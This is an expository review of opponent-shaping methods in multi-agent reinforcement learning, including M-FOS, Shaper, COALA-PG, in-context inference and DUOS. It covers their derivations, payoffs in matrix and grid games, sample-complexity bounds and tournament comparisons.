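M-FOS scored higher against all three opponents than it would have through mutual cooperation. The naive learner scored lower than it would have by always defecting. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then alternated between a policy that rewards cooperation poorly and one that defects. The learner's gradient steps were too small to reach the best response before the next switch, so it kept cooperating at the wrong times.

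To remove this advantage, Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against an opponent that sees the shaper's next policy and takes 1,000 gradient steps towards the best response to it. M-FOS still averaged −0.71. Its policy was close to a known extortion strategy, under which the opponent does best by cooperating but the extortioner gains more.

M-FOS exploited LOLA only when trained with the genetic algorithm. When M-FOS was trained with PPO, the two cooperated, with M-FOS earning −1.03 and LOLA −1.02. For each opponent, the table reports the better of the PPO and genetic algorithm results.

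In matching pennies, M-FOS won an average of 0.20 per round from a naive learner, while LOLA won 0.02. LOLA settled near random play, whereas M-FOS kept the learner switching between predictable patterns of play.

In Chicken, M-FOS scored −0.94 against LOLA's 0.87. M-FOS normally starts each lifetime with a random policy, and LOLA's first update leads it to drive straight before M-FOS has had time to influence it. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS learn its opening policy as well, M-FOS scored 0.5 and LOLA scored −1.5.

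Two M-FOS agents can train against each other without modeling each other's model of themselves, because each learns from its own returns. But such training is unstable and depends heavily on the starting point. Lu and colleagues therefore first paired each agent only with naive learners, then gradually increased the share of games against another M-FOS agent. The resulting pairs mostly played tit-for-tat and averaged −1.01.

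In the Coin Game, M-FOS scored 44.3 against a PPO learner, which scored −24.6. When two M-FOS agents played each other, each scored 20.6, while two PPO learners scored 4.3 each.

### Shaper: one network with two kinds of memory

In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) ask which parts of M-FOS are necessary. They distinguish two kinds of memory. History is what has happened so far in the current episode, which a player needs to reward or punish recent moves. Context is what happened in earlier episodes, which shows how the opponent's behaviour is changing as it learns.

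M-FOS uses a separate network for each kind of memory, and its context covers only the previous episode. Shaper uses a single recurrent network that chooses moves directly. Its hidden state, the numbers that serve as its memory, updates after every round, carries over from one episode to the next, and resets only when a lifetime ends. The network's weights stay fixed during a lifetime, so any adaptation to the opponent takes place in the hidden state.

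Khan and colleagues trained Shaper with evolution strategies. This method creates many variants of the weights by adding random noise, plays a lifetime with each, and moves the weights towards the variants that earned more. The method needs only the total return of each lifetime. In a demanding grid game described below, M-FOS earned 15.5 per episode with evolution strategies and 7.4 with PPO.

In the first of two experiments that tested the memory directly, the opponent in the prisoner's dilemma stopped learning after two episodes, which never happened in training. Shaper detected the change and began to defect, which was the best response to the frozen policy. It averaged −0.8 per round, compared with −1.25 for a version without context. This is limited evidence that context can help with an unfamiliar learning rule, because an opponent that stops learning is easy to exploit.

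In the second experiment, the agents played matching pennies and one version of Shaper lost its memory after every episode. With two rounds per episode, this version earned 0 and the full version earned 0.5. With 100 rounds per episode, both earned 0.5, because a long episode alone reveals enough about the opponent's current policy.

### Averaging over parallel games

Learning agents usually play a batch of games in parallel and compute one update from all of them. This is a problem for a shaper that keeps a separate hidden state for each game, because each hidden state contains information about only that game, while the opponent's next policy depends on the whole batch.

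M-FOS dealt with this by averaging over the batch, a step that Lu and colleagues did not discuss in detail. Khan and colleagues wrote it out as a formula. Before each round, the hidden state hᵢ in game i becomes

hᵢ ← λ · (average of h over all games) + (1 − λ) · hᵢ

The first part carries information about the whole batch, and the second keeps what is specific to game i. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 if the opponent has just defected and 0 otherwise, and the opponent has just defected in one of ten games. With λ = 0.5, the number becomes 0.55 in that game and 0.05 in the other nine. Every copy of the shaper now has some information about the defection, which will influence the opponent's update.

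Averaging helped M-FOS learn faster in the prisoner's dilemma, but it did not significantly improve M-FOS in matching pennies or Shaper in either game. Khan and colleagues suggest that averaging compensates for M-FOS's short context, and that Shaper's longer memory makes it unnecessary when the parallel games are similar.

The technique also assumes that the shaper plays in every game the opponent learns from. If the opponent also learned from games against other players, it would change in ways the shaper could not detect by averaging over its own games.

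### Shaper's results

Khan and colleagues trained each method against naive learners, froze its weights and tested it on newly initialised naive learners. The table gives average rewards per round in matrix games with sampled play. The Good Shepherd, a method published at about the same time as M-FOS, learns one fixed policy and uses only the previous round as memory.

| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Its opponent | Matching pennies | Its opponent |
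|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | −0.1 | −2.8 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| M-FOS | −0.6 | −2.3 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0 | −1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Two naive learners | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Shaper scored close to the maximum of 0 in the prisoner's dilemma, which is possible only if the opponent cooperates almost all the time while Shaper defects. The Good Shepherd could not win at matching pennies because the opponent can exploit any fixed habit.

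The same study casts doubt on Coin Game results. The Good Shepherd, which cannot remember whether the opponent has just taken the wrong coin, did slightly better there than Shaper. Khan and colleagues found that the positions on the grid often reveal this information. For example, if both players and a coin share a square, the players have almost certainly just raced for the same coin. They also found that a trained agent could stop a beginner from learning by reaching every coin first. High scores in the Coin Game may therefore reflect skill at collecting coins rather than influence over the opponent's learning.

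The Shaper paper favors a harder game, IPD in the Matrix. Two players with a limited view move around a grid and pick up "cooperate" and "defect" coins. When they interact, each player's mix of coins sets its probability of cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives rewards per episode against naive learners.

| Method | Its reward | Opponent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 22.4 | 21.5 |
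| M-FOS, evolution strategies | 15.5 | 23.9 |
| Good Shepherd | 16.2 | 24.4 |
| Two naive learners | 5.6 | 5.6 |

Here shaping benefited both players. Shaper influenced the learner by limiting the experience it learned from. In about the first 20 episodes, Shaper picked up nearly all the coins, especially the "defect" ones, so the learner could collect little except "cooperate" coins. The learner earned some reward from these and became more likely to collect them later.

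Performance was much less predictable when the trained shapers met one another, which none of them had done in training. Shaper earned 28.6 per episode against the Good Shepherd but only 7.3 against M-FOS, and two copies of the Good Shepherd earned nothing against each other. In Lee and colleagues' 2026 tournaments, Shaper and M-FOS ranked second and third of the four methods that entered all five games, although both often crashed in Chicken.

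### How much practice the meta-game needs

A shaper that practised for 1,000 lifetimes, each with 100 episodes of 20 rounds, would play two million rounds before the first scored one. A scored lifetime in the matrix-game tournaments has 1,000 rounds, so the practice would be 2,000 times as long.

Actual training runs can be far longer. Lee and colleagues say the self-play version of M-FOS trains for about 2.8 million practice lifetimes in the prisoner's dilemma. At the same lifetime length, that would be 5.6 billion rounds, although in matrix games M-FOS calculates the returns exactly instead of playing the rounds.

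*Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (Fung, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives an upper bound on the practice needed to learn to shape. M-FOS is hard to analyse because its states and actions are continuous, so the paper studies a simplified version, R-FOS. R-FOS divides the possible policies into a grid with spacing λ and keeps a table with an entry for every combination of state and action in the meta-game. It assumes the maximum reward for any combination it has tried fewer than m times, which makes it explore all of them.

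The analysis rests on several assumptions:

- Episodes and lifetimes have a fixed length, and rewards are bounded.
- The underlying game has a finite number of situations and actions.
- The opponents are naive Q-learners that store their action values in a table.
- A small change in the players' policies causes only a small change in the shaper's return and in the probabilities of the opponent's next policy.

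An opponent that switches abruptly to another action when two values cross could violate the last condition. The analysis also leaves out self-play between shapers.

Let n be the number of players and K the number of situations multiplied by the number of actions. If R-FOS observes all players' policies, then with high probability it performs within ε of the best possible shaper, apart from an error caused by the grid, in all but about

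(2√(nK)/λ + 1)^(2nK) · (2√K/λ + 1)^K / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶)

episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here γ is the discount factor across episodes. The important feature is that K appears in the exponents. In matching pennies with a single round, K is 2, and with λ = 1 the numerator is about 5.7 million. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma there are five situations and two actions, so K is 10 and the numerator exceeds 10⁴⁸. A spacing of 1 is already very coarse, because the action values in this analysis lie between 0 and 1.

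If R-FOS observes past play instead of policies, the first factor becomes K^(2nh), where h is the length of the observed history. The required practice then grows exponentially with h.

Fung and colleagues tested this second case in single-round matching pennies. Even there, they could not run the version that observes policies, because its table did not fit in memory. They also simplified the history version, so that the shaper saw only the last h actions and chose heads or tails directly. With two players and K = 2, the bound predicts that each extra step of history multiplies the practice needed by 2⁴ = 16. For h = 2, 3 and 4, they found growth consistent with exponential scaling.

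The test was small, with three history lengths and three runs of each, and it varied the shaper's memory rather than the number of situations or actions in the game. The bound also describes how much experience is enough for a method that explores every table entry. Neural networks can generalise from similar situations, which is how M-FOS learned the prisoner's dilemma in far fewer than 10⁴⁸ episodes, but no comparable guarantee covers the neural-network version.

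### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* adapts Shaper to language models as ShapeLLM. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have no recurrent hidden state, so ShapeLLM puts both kinds of memory into the prompt. The shaper sees the last round's result and a running count of outcomes from the whole lifetime, such as how often both players cooperated, while the opponent sees only the last round's result.

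Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small model from 2024, and chose each action by producing a single token. A lifetime consisted of five parallel games, each with five episodes of 20 rounds. Both players trained with PPO, but the shaper did so only once per lifetime. The table gives average rewards per round over five training runs with a shaper and five or ten without one.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
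|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The opponent could therefore have scored at least 1 by always defecting, but by the end of training it cooperated almost unconditionally. In the last row, the researchers raised the shaper's own payoff for mutual cooperation to 6, and the shaper led the opponent to cooperate without exploiting it.

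To check whether the extra information in the prompt could explain these results, the researchers gave one of two naive learners a count of outcomes from the current episode. The pair still defected in the prisoner's dilemma and broke even in matching pennies. In Chicken, the better-informed learner initially seemed to gain an advantage, but the advantage went to its opponent when the researchers changed the opponent's action labels, which altered the opponent's starting behaviour.

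They also varied the opponent's initial probability of cooperating, setting it to about 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and the shaper earned between 3.95 and 3.99 in each case. However, they trained a new shaper for each opponent, adjusted some training settings to suit that opponent, and then scored the shaper against the same opponent. These results show that one language model can shape another over a long period of joint training, but not that a trained shaper can influence an opponent it has not trained against. Piche and colleagues came closer to testing that when they froze their Advantage Alignment agents and trained new learners against them.

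### More than two players

A single shaper has less influence when it faces several learners at once. In the prisoner's dilemma used by Souly and colleagues, each player who cooperates gives up 1 point and adds 2 to every other player's reward. Suppose the shaper's probability of cooperating equals the share of the other players who cooperated in the last round, and the learners ignore one another's moves. With one learner, switching to cooperation raises the shaper's probability of cooperating from 0 to 1, so the learner gives up 1 point and gains 2. With two learners, each controls only half of the shaper's response, so a learner who cooperates gains back just the 1 point it gave up. With four learners, it gains back only 0.5.

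Souly and colleagues extended Shaper to games with three to five players. All the learners update after each episode, while the shaper updates its memory. They added a Shaper agent, a LOLA agent or another naive learner to a group of naive learners and compared the results. Shaper produced higher total rewards than LOLA in most games, but the advantage of both methods over naive learning shrank as the number of players grew.

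Games that require a majority to cooperate were especially difficult. In Stag Hunt, for example, the hunt succeeds only if more than half the players join. In a tragedy of the commons, everyone receives a benefit if enough players pay a cost. The number of players alone does not determine the difficulty. The tragedy of the commons requires at least three players to pay in both its four-player and five-player versions. If everyone chooses at random, at least three pay 31% of the time with four players and 50% with five, so learners find the good outcome more easily in the larger group.

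Adding more shapers raised total rewards in Snowdrift, a game in which one player must clear a road that everyone uses, because the shapers coordinated on which naive learner would do the work. In the prisoner's dilemma, total rewards were highest when about a third of the players were shapers. When shapers formed a majority, they exploited the remaining learners so heavily that the group as a whole did worse. The shapers had trained together as a fixed group, so they had practised with each other as well as with the kind of learner they were trying to influence.

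## COALA-PG and in-context inference: identifying the opponent from the history of play

Shaper adapts to an opponent through the memory of a single recurrent network. COALA-PG ("co-agent learning-aware policy gradients") trains a similar network by gradient steps instead of evolution strategies. In February 2026, Weis and colleagues removed the naive learners from training. Agents trained by either method need only the history of play at deployment.

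### How memory takes the place of learning

A sequence model keeps a running summary, h, of the inputs it has read. After each round it updates the summary, then uses it to choose the next action:

h(t+1) = f(h(t), result of round t)

probability of each action = g(h(t+1))

As with Shaper, the weights inside f and g stay fixed after training, and the agent adapts only through its summary. If an opponent has cooperated a little more in each episode, the summary can record that trend, and the network can respond in the way that earned the most reward after similar trends in training. This is called in-context learning.

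In the prisoner's dilemma, a COALA-PG agent's memory covers a lifetime of 20 episodes of 10 rounds each. In each round, the agent's only input is what both players did in the previous round. The naive learners it trains against use the same kind of network, but their memory resets after every episode, so they carry experience from one episode to the next only by changing their weights.

### Deriving the COALA-PG gradient

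Suppose a naive learner updates from a batch of B parallel games, and the shaper plays in all of them with a separate memory for each. Write r(t,b) for the shaper's reward in round t of game b, counting rounds across the whole lifetime. It tries to maximise

J = E[ (1/B) · Σ_b Σₜ r(t,b) ]

As in the M-FOS derivation, only the shaper's own choices depend directly on its weights θ₁, so the opponent's learning rule drops out. With g(t,b) for the gradient of the log-probability of the shaper's action,

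∇J = E[ Σ_b Σₜ g(t,b) · (1/B) · (rewards in all B games from round t onwards) ]

Some terms in this sum average to zero and can be dropped. The games affect one another only through the opponent's weights, which do not change until the episode ends. Until then, a move in one game cannot affect rewards in the others. Let C(t,b) be the shaper's return over the rest of the current episode in game b, and F(t) its return over all later episodes, averaged across the B games. Then

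∇J = E[ Σ_b Σₜ g(t,b) · ( C(t,b)/B + F(t) ) ]

Meulemans and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true gradient on average.

"Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients" also shows how COALA-PG relates to LOLA. If the agent remembers only the current episode, and the naive learners start with the weights of the other shapers in the group, COALA-PG estimates a gradient close to LOLA's. But COALA-PG counts the return after every predicted update, whereas LOLA counts only the return after the last one. COALA-PG also allows for noise in the opponent's updates.

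### Why the opponent's batch matters

An estimate that ignores the batch can be wrong. Suppose, for example, that B = 16 and that cooperating at a certain point lowers the shaper's return in the current episode by 1. If the shaper cooperated at that point in all 16 games, the opponent's update would raise the shaper's later return by 4 per game. The net gain would be 3 per game, so the gradient should favour cooperation.

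The opponent averages its update over the batch of 16 games, so cooperating in one game has only a sixteenth of the effect. That cooperation raises the later return by 0.25 in each of the 16 games, but an estimator that treats each game as a separate lifetime credits it only with the 0.25 in its own game.

| Estimator | Credit for cooperating in one game | Total over 16 games |
|---|---|---|
| COALA-PG | −1/16 + 0.25 = 0.19 | +3 |
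| Each game treated separately | (−1 + 0.25)/16 = −0.05 | −0.75 |
| M-FOS with sampled play | −1 + 0.25 = −0.75 | −12 |

The M-FOS formula averages later returns over the batch correctly, but it does not divide the current return by B. Both faulty estimators therefore give the current episode 16 times too much weight relative to later ones, which pushes the shaper towards defection. Meulemans and colleagues measured the gradient during training and found that the part from later episodes nearly vanished for these estimators but not for COALA-PG. They took the M-FOS formula from its public code. The problem does not affect the original M-FOS results in matrix games, which used exact returns.

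The correction does not apply against another COALA-PG agent, whose weights stay fixed for the whole lifetime, because the parallel games are then independent and the ordinary policy gradient is correct. The training program therefore needs information about which opponents are naive learners, even though the agent's network does not receive it.

### Extortion and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

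Meulemans and colleagues first studied policies with five probabilities, using exact returns. Agents trained to shape, which they call learning-aware agents, learned to extort naive learners, much as M-FOS did. When two agents with extortionate policies then trained against each other, both came to cooperate, because an extortionate policy also rewards its opponent for cooperating more.

Cooperation emerged in groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents, but groups of only learning-aware agents remained stuck in mutual defection. Constant defection is not an equilibrium in a mixed group, because an agent can gain by sometimes cooperating after the other player has cooperated, which teaches naive learners to cooperate. Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium either, because a slightly different policy shapes naive learners faster. The policies that replaced tit-for-tat still cooperated fully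 with each other.

This account also explains why pairs of LOLA agents cooperate when they look ahead a few updates but earn little when they look ahead 20. The learner each agent predicts starts from the other agent's current policy, so after a few updates it still behaves much like another shaper. After 20, it behaves like a naive learner, and each agent learns to extort it. A LOLA policy trained to look ahead 20 updates did extort a new naive learner.

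The researchers then trained recurrent networks from sampled play, with 16 parallel games per opponent. When they faced only naive learners, COALA-PG agents encouraged cooperation early in the lifetime and exploited it towards the end. Agents that used the same network with the M-FOS formula defected from the start and earned less.

In the mixed setting, four learning-aware agents trained together and met a naive learner 75% of the time. The agents were not told which type of opponent they faced, so they had to infer from play whether to extort or cooperate. COALA-PG agents extorted the naive learners and cooperated with each other. Groups trained with either faulty estimator ended up defecting, as did COALA-PG agents when the researchers removed the naive learners.

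In another experiment, COALA-PG agents trained alongside M-FOS agents and naive learners. When COALA-PG agents played M-FOS agents, they averaged 0.850 per round and the M-FOS agents averaged 0.853. Steady cooperation yields 1. M-FOS agents can therefore learn to cooperate when their partners make it worthwhile.

COALA-PG also worked in CleanUp-lite, a small grid game in which apples grow only if someone cleans a polluted river. Its agents shared the cleaning more fairly than agents trained with the other estimators, and "zapped" each other less often (a zap freezes a player for five steps). In the mixed version of this game, the naive learners started with copies of the trained agents' weights, because they would have learned too slowly from scratch.

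The cooperative result has not yet been replicated. No code is available for COALA-PG, so Lee and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper. Their version learned to shape naive learners faster than the original, but in the mixed setting it scored 0.035 on their measure of recovery, far below the pass mark of 0.5. Another attempt with the original number of optimiser steps also failed.

### Cooperation without naive learners

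Weis and colleagues argue that training does not need opponents that update their weights during a lifetime. An agent that adapts through its memory already learns within an episode, so other agents can shape it during that episode.

In half of its training episodes, an agent plays another agent that is also in training. In the other half, it plays a fixed policy of five probabilities, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Episodes last 100 rounds, and the agents receive no information about their opponents. Cooperating is the better choice against only a minority of the random policies, so an agent does better if it works out which kind of opponent it has.

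The researchers tested two training methods. One was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard policy gradient algorithm. The other was Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), which works as follows:

1. A recurrent network learns to predict the whole record of play: the agent's own actions, what it observes and its rewards. It starts with 200,000 games between random five-number policies.
2. Before each move, the agent uses the network as a simulator. It plays out each possible action for 15 rounds and averages the returns to estimate the action's value, Q.
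3. It multiplies the network's predicted probability for each action by exp(0.01 · Q) and rescales the results to add up to 1. An action worth 10 points more than the alternative thus gains about 10% in relative probability.
4. After 20,000 new games, a fresh network trains on all the games collected so far. The process repeats for 30 phases.

With both methods, agents in the mixed pool learned to cooperate with each other. The researchers then traced the mechanism in stages.

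First, they trained an agent only against the random policies. It learned to identify a fixed opponent and approach the best response within one episode. Next, they froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, earning about 0.9 per round with PPI and 1.25 with A2C. Finally, two extortionate agents trained against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within episodes, and the weight updates reinforced it.

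The last stage was less reliable with A2C. Some pairs cooperated at first and later fell back into defection, depending on the random seed.

Agents did not cooperate when they no longer had to infer who their opponent was. In one test, they received each fixed opponent's exact action probabilities and a marker for each learning opponent, and they ended in mutual defection. This is probably because an agent with this information can choose its best response without adapting during the episode, so other agents have no adaptation to shape. Agents trained without the random policies also defected, though for PPI that test also changed the initial data, replacing games between random policies with random moves.

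The method therefore needs no explicit split between naive learners and shapers. Each agent fills both roles by learning on two time scales, quickly through its memory and slowly through its weights. The training program does not need a learning rule, step size or batch size for an opponent that updates during play, but it still has to supply a varied pool of opponents.

### Self-prediction and the limits of a correct model

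PPI is a practical version of a theory that Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) set out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. In this theory, agents predict their own actions as well as the world around them, so they can treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. For example, an agent playing against an exact copy of itself expects that if it cooperates, the copy will too, so it has a reason to cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

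Self-prediction might therefore contribute to cooperation between PPI agents, but it cannot explain the whole result, because the A2C agents also learned to cooperate in the mixed pool and had no predictive model of their own actions.

Weis and colleagues analysed the case where PPI training converges and every agent's model predicts actual play perfectly. Each agent's policy is then a best response to its own model, but that model needs to be correct only about situations that occur. If two agents always defect, each may wrongly expect cooperation to bring the worst possible outcome, and because neither ever cooperates, neither discovers the mistake. The analysis therefore does not guarantee that training will lead to cooperation.

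### An opponent outside the pool

Suppose an agent has trained against two equally common types of opponent. One cooperates with probability 0.9 in every round and the other with probability 0.1. Each cooperative move is nine times as likely from the first type, so three in a row bring the odds to 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1. The agent's probability that it faces the first type is then about 99.9%.

The actual opponent belongs to neither type. It cooperates three times and then defects in every later round. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mistake would not lower the agent's payoff, because defecting is the best response to both types. It matters in a Stag Hunt where hunting stag yields 4 if the other player joins and 0 otherwise, while hunting hares always yields 3. The agent should then hunt stag only if it thinks the other player is more than 75% likely to cooperate.

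| Round | Odds for the cooperative type | Predicted chance of cooperation | Agent's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 729 to 1 | 90% | Stag | 0 |
| 5 | 81 to 1 | 89% | Stag | 0 |
| 6 | 9 to 1 | 82% | Stag | 0 |
| 7 | 1 to 1 | 50% | Hare | 3 |
| 8 | 1 to 9 | 18% | Hare | 3 |

In rounds 4 to 6, the agent scores 9 points less than it would have by hunting hares. By round 8 its predictions are nearly right, but it believes it faces the uncooperative type and would again be slow to notice if the opponent went back to cooperating. The agent would lose more points to a longer deception. After 20 cooperative moves, it would make the wrong choice for the next 20 rounds.

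Adding the real opponent to the training pool helps even if such opponents are rare. If 1% of training opponents cooperate three times and then always defect, the agent still hunts stag in round 4. After the first defection, the agent's estimate of the chance that its opponent will cooperate falls to 70%, so it switches to hares in round 5 and loses 3 points instead of 9.

This illustrates what Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues call the "grain of truth" condition. An agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule will eventually predict correctly if the true course of events, including any learning by the other players, is among the possibilities it considers. Their idealised agent meets the condition by considering every computable possibility. A trained network has only its training pool to act as a prior. The network also only approximates Bayes' rule, and may do worse than the table suggests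 after histories that were rare in training.

### What training fixes in advance

Both methods move assumptions about the opponent and the game into training. The table gives the settings for the mixed pools in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Fixed in training | COALA-PG | In-context inference |
|---|---|---|
| Game | One set of payoffs, 20 episodes of 10 rounds | The same payoffs, one episode of 100 rounds |
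| Opponents | Naive learners with 10 sets of starting weights, and other COALA-PG agents | Random five-number policies and other agents in training |
| How opponents learn during play | Naive learners take an A2C step of size 0.005 after each episode, from 16 games | Fixed policies do not learn, and other agents adapt through memory |
| Practice per agent | 1.2 billion rounds | 80 million recorded rounds (PPI) |

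The COALA-PG pool has limited variety. The output layers of its ten naive learners start at zero, so they all begin by cooperating half the time in every situation. They also share one learning rule and one step size.

The PPI figure leaves out the simulated rounds that the agent plays before each move. A2C needed far more training. Its agents had not converged after 70,000 updates with batches of 4,096 games, or about 29 billion rounds.

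A player with one lifetime could practice this way beforehand only if it knew the payoffs and could simulate plausible opponents. Some learning rules offer guarantees without a training pool, but they guarantee less than successful shaping would achieve.

### Evidence on unfamiliar opponents

Most experiments test agents on the kinds of opponent they met in training. Weis and colleagues report tests against particular fixed strategies, but these come from the same family as the training pool, in which each strategy is defined by five numbers. The M-FOS agents that cooperated with COALA-PG had trained alongside it. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, shapers stopped cooperating sooner when the language models they faced began more cooperatively, but each shaper had trained against the opponent it faced.

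The extortion experiment is an indirect test, because the frozen agent had trained only against random five-number policies and the extortionist that learned to exploit it was outside that pool. In that game, when an opponent gets 1.25 per round, the other player can get at most 0.5, half the payoff from mutual cooperation. The test is severe because the extortionist trained specifically against the frozen agent, but it shows that skill at identifying simple opponents does not protect an agent from a more sophisticated one.

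The tournaments of Lee and colleagues come closer to testing against unfamiliar opponents. Their reconstruction of COALA-PG was trained only against naive learners because the mixed training had failed. It finished last of nine in the prisoner's dilemma, averaging 1.54 points per round, where mutual cooperation scores 3 and mutual defection scores 1.

The reconstruction did poorly even against the tournament's naive learner, scoring 2.02 to the learner's 1.93. Against the same learner, M-FOS scored 3.88 and Shaper scored 3.53. The reconstruction had trained against neural networks over 20 episodes of 10 rounds, whereas the tournament's learner adjusted a table of five probabilities by exact gradient steps over 50 episodes of 20 rounds. M-FOS had trained against a learner with the same update rule and step size, and Shaper had trained in the tournament's format.

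The low score could therefore reflect a failure to adapt to an unfamiliar learner, but faults in the reconstruction may also have contributed. To separate these effects, researchers would need to test the same trained agent against learners that differ from its training opponents in one respect at a time, such as step size or memory.

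## DUOS: a learned update rule that reads only the agent's own experience

Shaper and COALA-PG adapt to an opponent through the memory of the network that plays the game. DUOS ("discovered update rule for opponent shaping"), the method of Lee and colleagues, uses separate networks for learning and playing. A meta-network computes how the policy should change after each episode. A second network, which starts afresh in every lifetime, holds the policy and plays the game. After training, DUOS receives no information about its opponent except the opponent's moves.

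### From an episode's record to a new policy

In the matrix games, DUOS's policy is the usual set of five probabilities. The meta-network adjusts their log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which are 0 when p is one half. Each update has four steps:

1. For each of the five situations, DUOS records how often it occurred in the last episode, its own average reward there, its current probability of cooperating, and an estimate of how often the opponent cooperated.
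2. A recurrent network reads these figures and DUOS's own payoff matrix, and adds to a memory that lasts for the whole lifetime.
3. The meta-network outputs a change in log-odds for each situation, always between −1 and 1.
4. DUOS adjusts the weights of the playing network until its policy matches the new log-odds.

The estimate of the opponent's behaviour is simple:

(rounds in which the opponent cooperated + 1) / (rounds spent in the situation + 2)

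The estimate is 67% if the opponent cooperated in three of four rounds, and 50% if the situation never arose. The limit on each change still allows fast learning, since a probability that starts at 50% can reach 73% after one episode, 88% after two and 95% after three.

DUOS never receives the opponent's weights, policy, payoffs, rewards or learning rule, and it has no simulator or unscored practice at deployment. It needs to know its own payoffs in advance. The rule may also encode some knowledge of the opponent's payoffs, because the naive learners it trained against all pursued the payoffs of the training game.

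### What meta-training uses

Practice lifetimes last 100 episodes. The training program calculates V(k), the exact expected return of DUOS's policy after k updates, from both players' policies. It then adjusts the meta-network's weights to increase

J = E[ Σₖ w(k) · V(k) ]

The weights w(k) favour fast learning. A policy from the first ten updates counts 16 times as much as one from after the fiftieth.

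To find improvements, the program adds random noise to the log-odds changes and plays four lifetimes from the same starting policies. Let G(k) be the weighted value of all policies after a given change, and b(k) the average of that value in the other three lifetimes. Each change contributes

(G(k) − b(k)) · ∇ log(probability of the noisy change)

to the gradient, so changes that led to better results than in the other lifetimes become more likely. As in M-FOS, the formula contains no derivative of the opponent's learning rule. The program only has to run the opponent.

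Training has two stages, with different mixtures of opponents.

| Practice opponent | Weight in first stage | Weight in second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of DUOS | 40% | 30% |
| Naive learners | 40% | 25% |
| Fixed strategies | 20% | 15% |
| Trained exploiters | 0% | 30% |

Each fixed strategy in the first stage either almost always cooperates or almost always defects. The second stage adds other opponents, including tit-for-tat and one that plays a random policy for up to ten episodes before it starts to learn.

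An exploiter is a network trained to earn as much as possible against the current version of DUOS. It has access to DUOS's policy and can choose its own after DUOS has updated. Lee and colleagues trained an exploiter, added it to the pool, trained DUOS further and repeated the cycle six times.

The two stages together use about a million practice lifetimes, or two billion rounds, not counting the exploiters' own training. DUOS needs little information during the scored game, but training it beforehand requires a simulator, both players' payoffs and a supply of plausible opponents.

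### The tournaments

Lee and colleagues held one tournament for each of five games. In the matrix games, every pair of trained agents played 128 lifetimes of 50 episodes, with 20 rounds per episode. Lifetimes in the Coin Game had 16 episodes. An entrant's score was its average reward per round (per step in the Coin Game) against all opponents except copies of itself.

The entrants had unequal access to information. In the matrix games, DUOS, Shaper, the rebuilt COALA-PG and a history-based version of M-FOS received only moves and, in some cases, their own rewards. The standard M-FOS and the naive learner also received the opponent's policy, LOLA and POLA received its payoffs, and Reciprocator received both.

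To combine scores across games, the researchers rescaled them so that the best entrant in each game got 1 and the worst got 0. The table gives the original scores in each game, followed by the means of the rescaled scores.

| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Coin Game | Rescaled mean, four matrix games | Rescaled mean, five games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
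| DUOS | 2.18 | 0.07 | 1.52 | 3.42 | 0.05 | 0.849 | 0.815 |
| Shaper | 1.94 | 0.12 | 1.35 | 3.58 | 0.33 | 0.641 | 0.713 |
| M-FOS | 1.91 | 0.01 | 1.34 | 3.67 | 0.19 | 0.557 | 0.614 |
| Naive learner | 1.64 | −0.20 | 1.53 | 3.34 | −0.29 | 0.414 | 0.391 |
| LOLA with opponent model | 1.96 | −0.08 | 1.49 | 3.55 | | 0.642 | |
| POLA with opponent model | 1.79 | 0.03 | 1.34 | 3.60 | | 0.506 | |
| M-FOS, history-based | 1.73 | 0.04 | | | | | |
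| Reciprocator | 1.64 | | 1.56 | 2.76 | −0.56 | | |
| COALA-PG, rebuilt | 1.54 | | | | | | |

DUOS had the highest rescaled mean, but its lead over Shaper depends on Chicken. Without that game, Shaper would average 0.883 and DUOS 0.812. The rescaling also exaggerates the differences in Chicken, where all seven entrants earned similar amounts. DUOS's 1.52 points per round became 0.829, and Shaper's 1.35 became 0.032. The published 95% intervals, 0.78 to 0.85 for DUOS and 0.64 to 0.78 for Shaper, reflect variation between training runs but not the choice of games.

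The prisoner's dilemma result is stronger. DUOS averaged 2.18 points per round, followed by LOLA with 1.96 and Shaper with 1.94. DUOS scored this high partly by exploiting the naive learner, against which it earned 3.96. With games against the naive learner left out of every average, DUOS still leads LOLA by 1.93 to 1.83. However, Shaper may be better than its score suggests, because the version tested fell slightly short of its reproduction target in this game.

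DUOS came first in the prisoner's dilemma despite earning less than its opponent in six of eight pairings. The tournament counts total reward, so a high score matters more than beating the opponent. But DUOS rarely came close to the 3 points that mutual cooperation earns when it played other methods. It earned 2.58 against LOLA but only 1.28 against POLA.

In matching pennies, DUOS finished second to Shaper. Its average margin was positive against every opponent, though close to zero against POLA. After only ten episodes (200 rounds), DUOS ranked first in the prisoner's dilemma and second in matching pennies and Chicken, but sixth of seven in Stag Hunt.

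### The evidence for shaping

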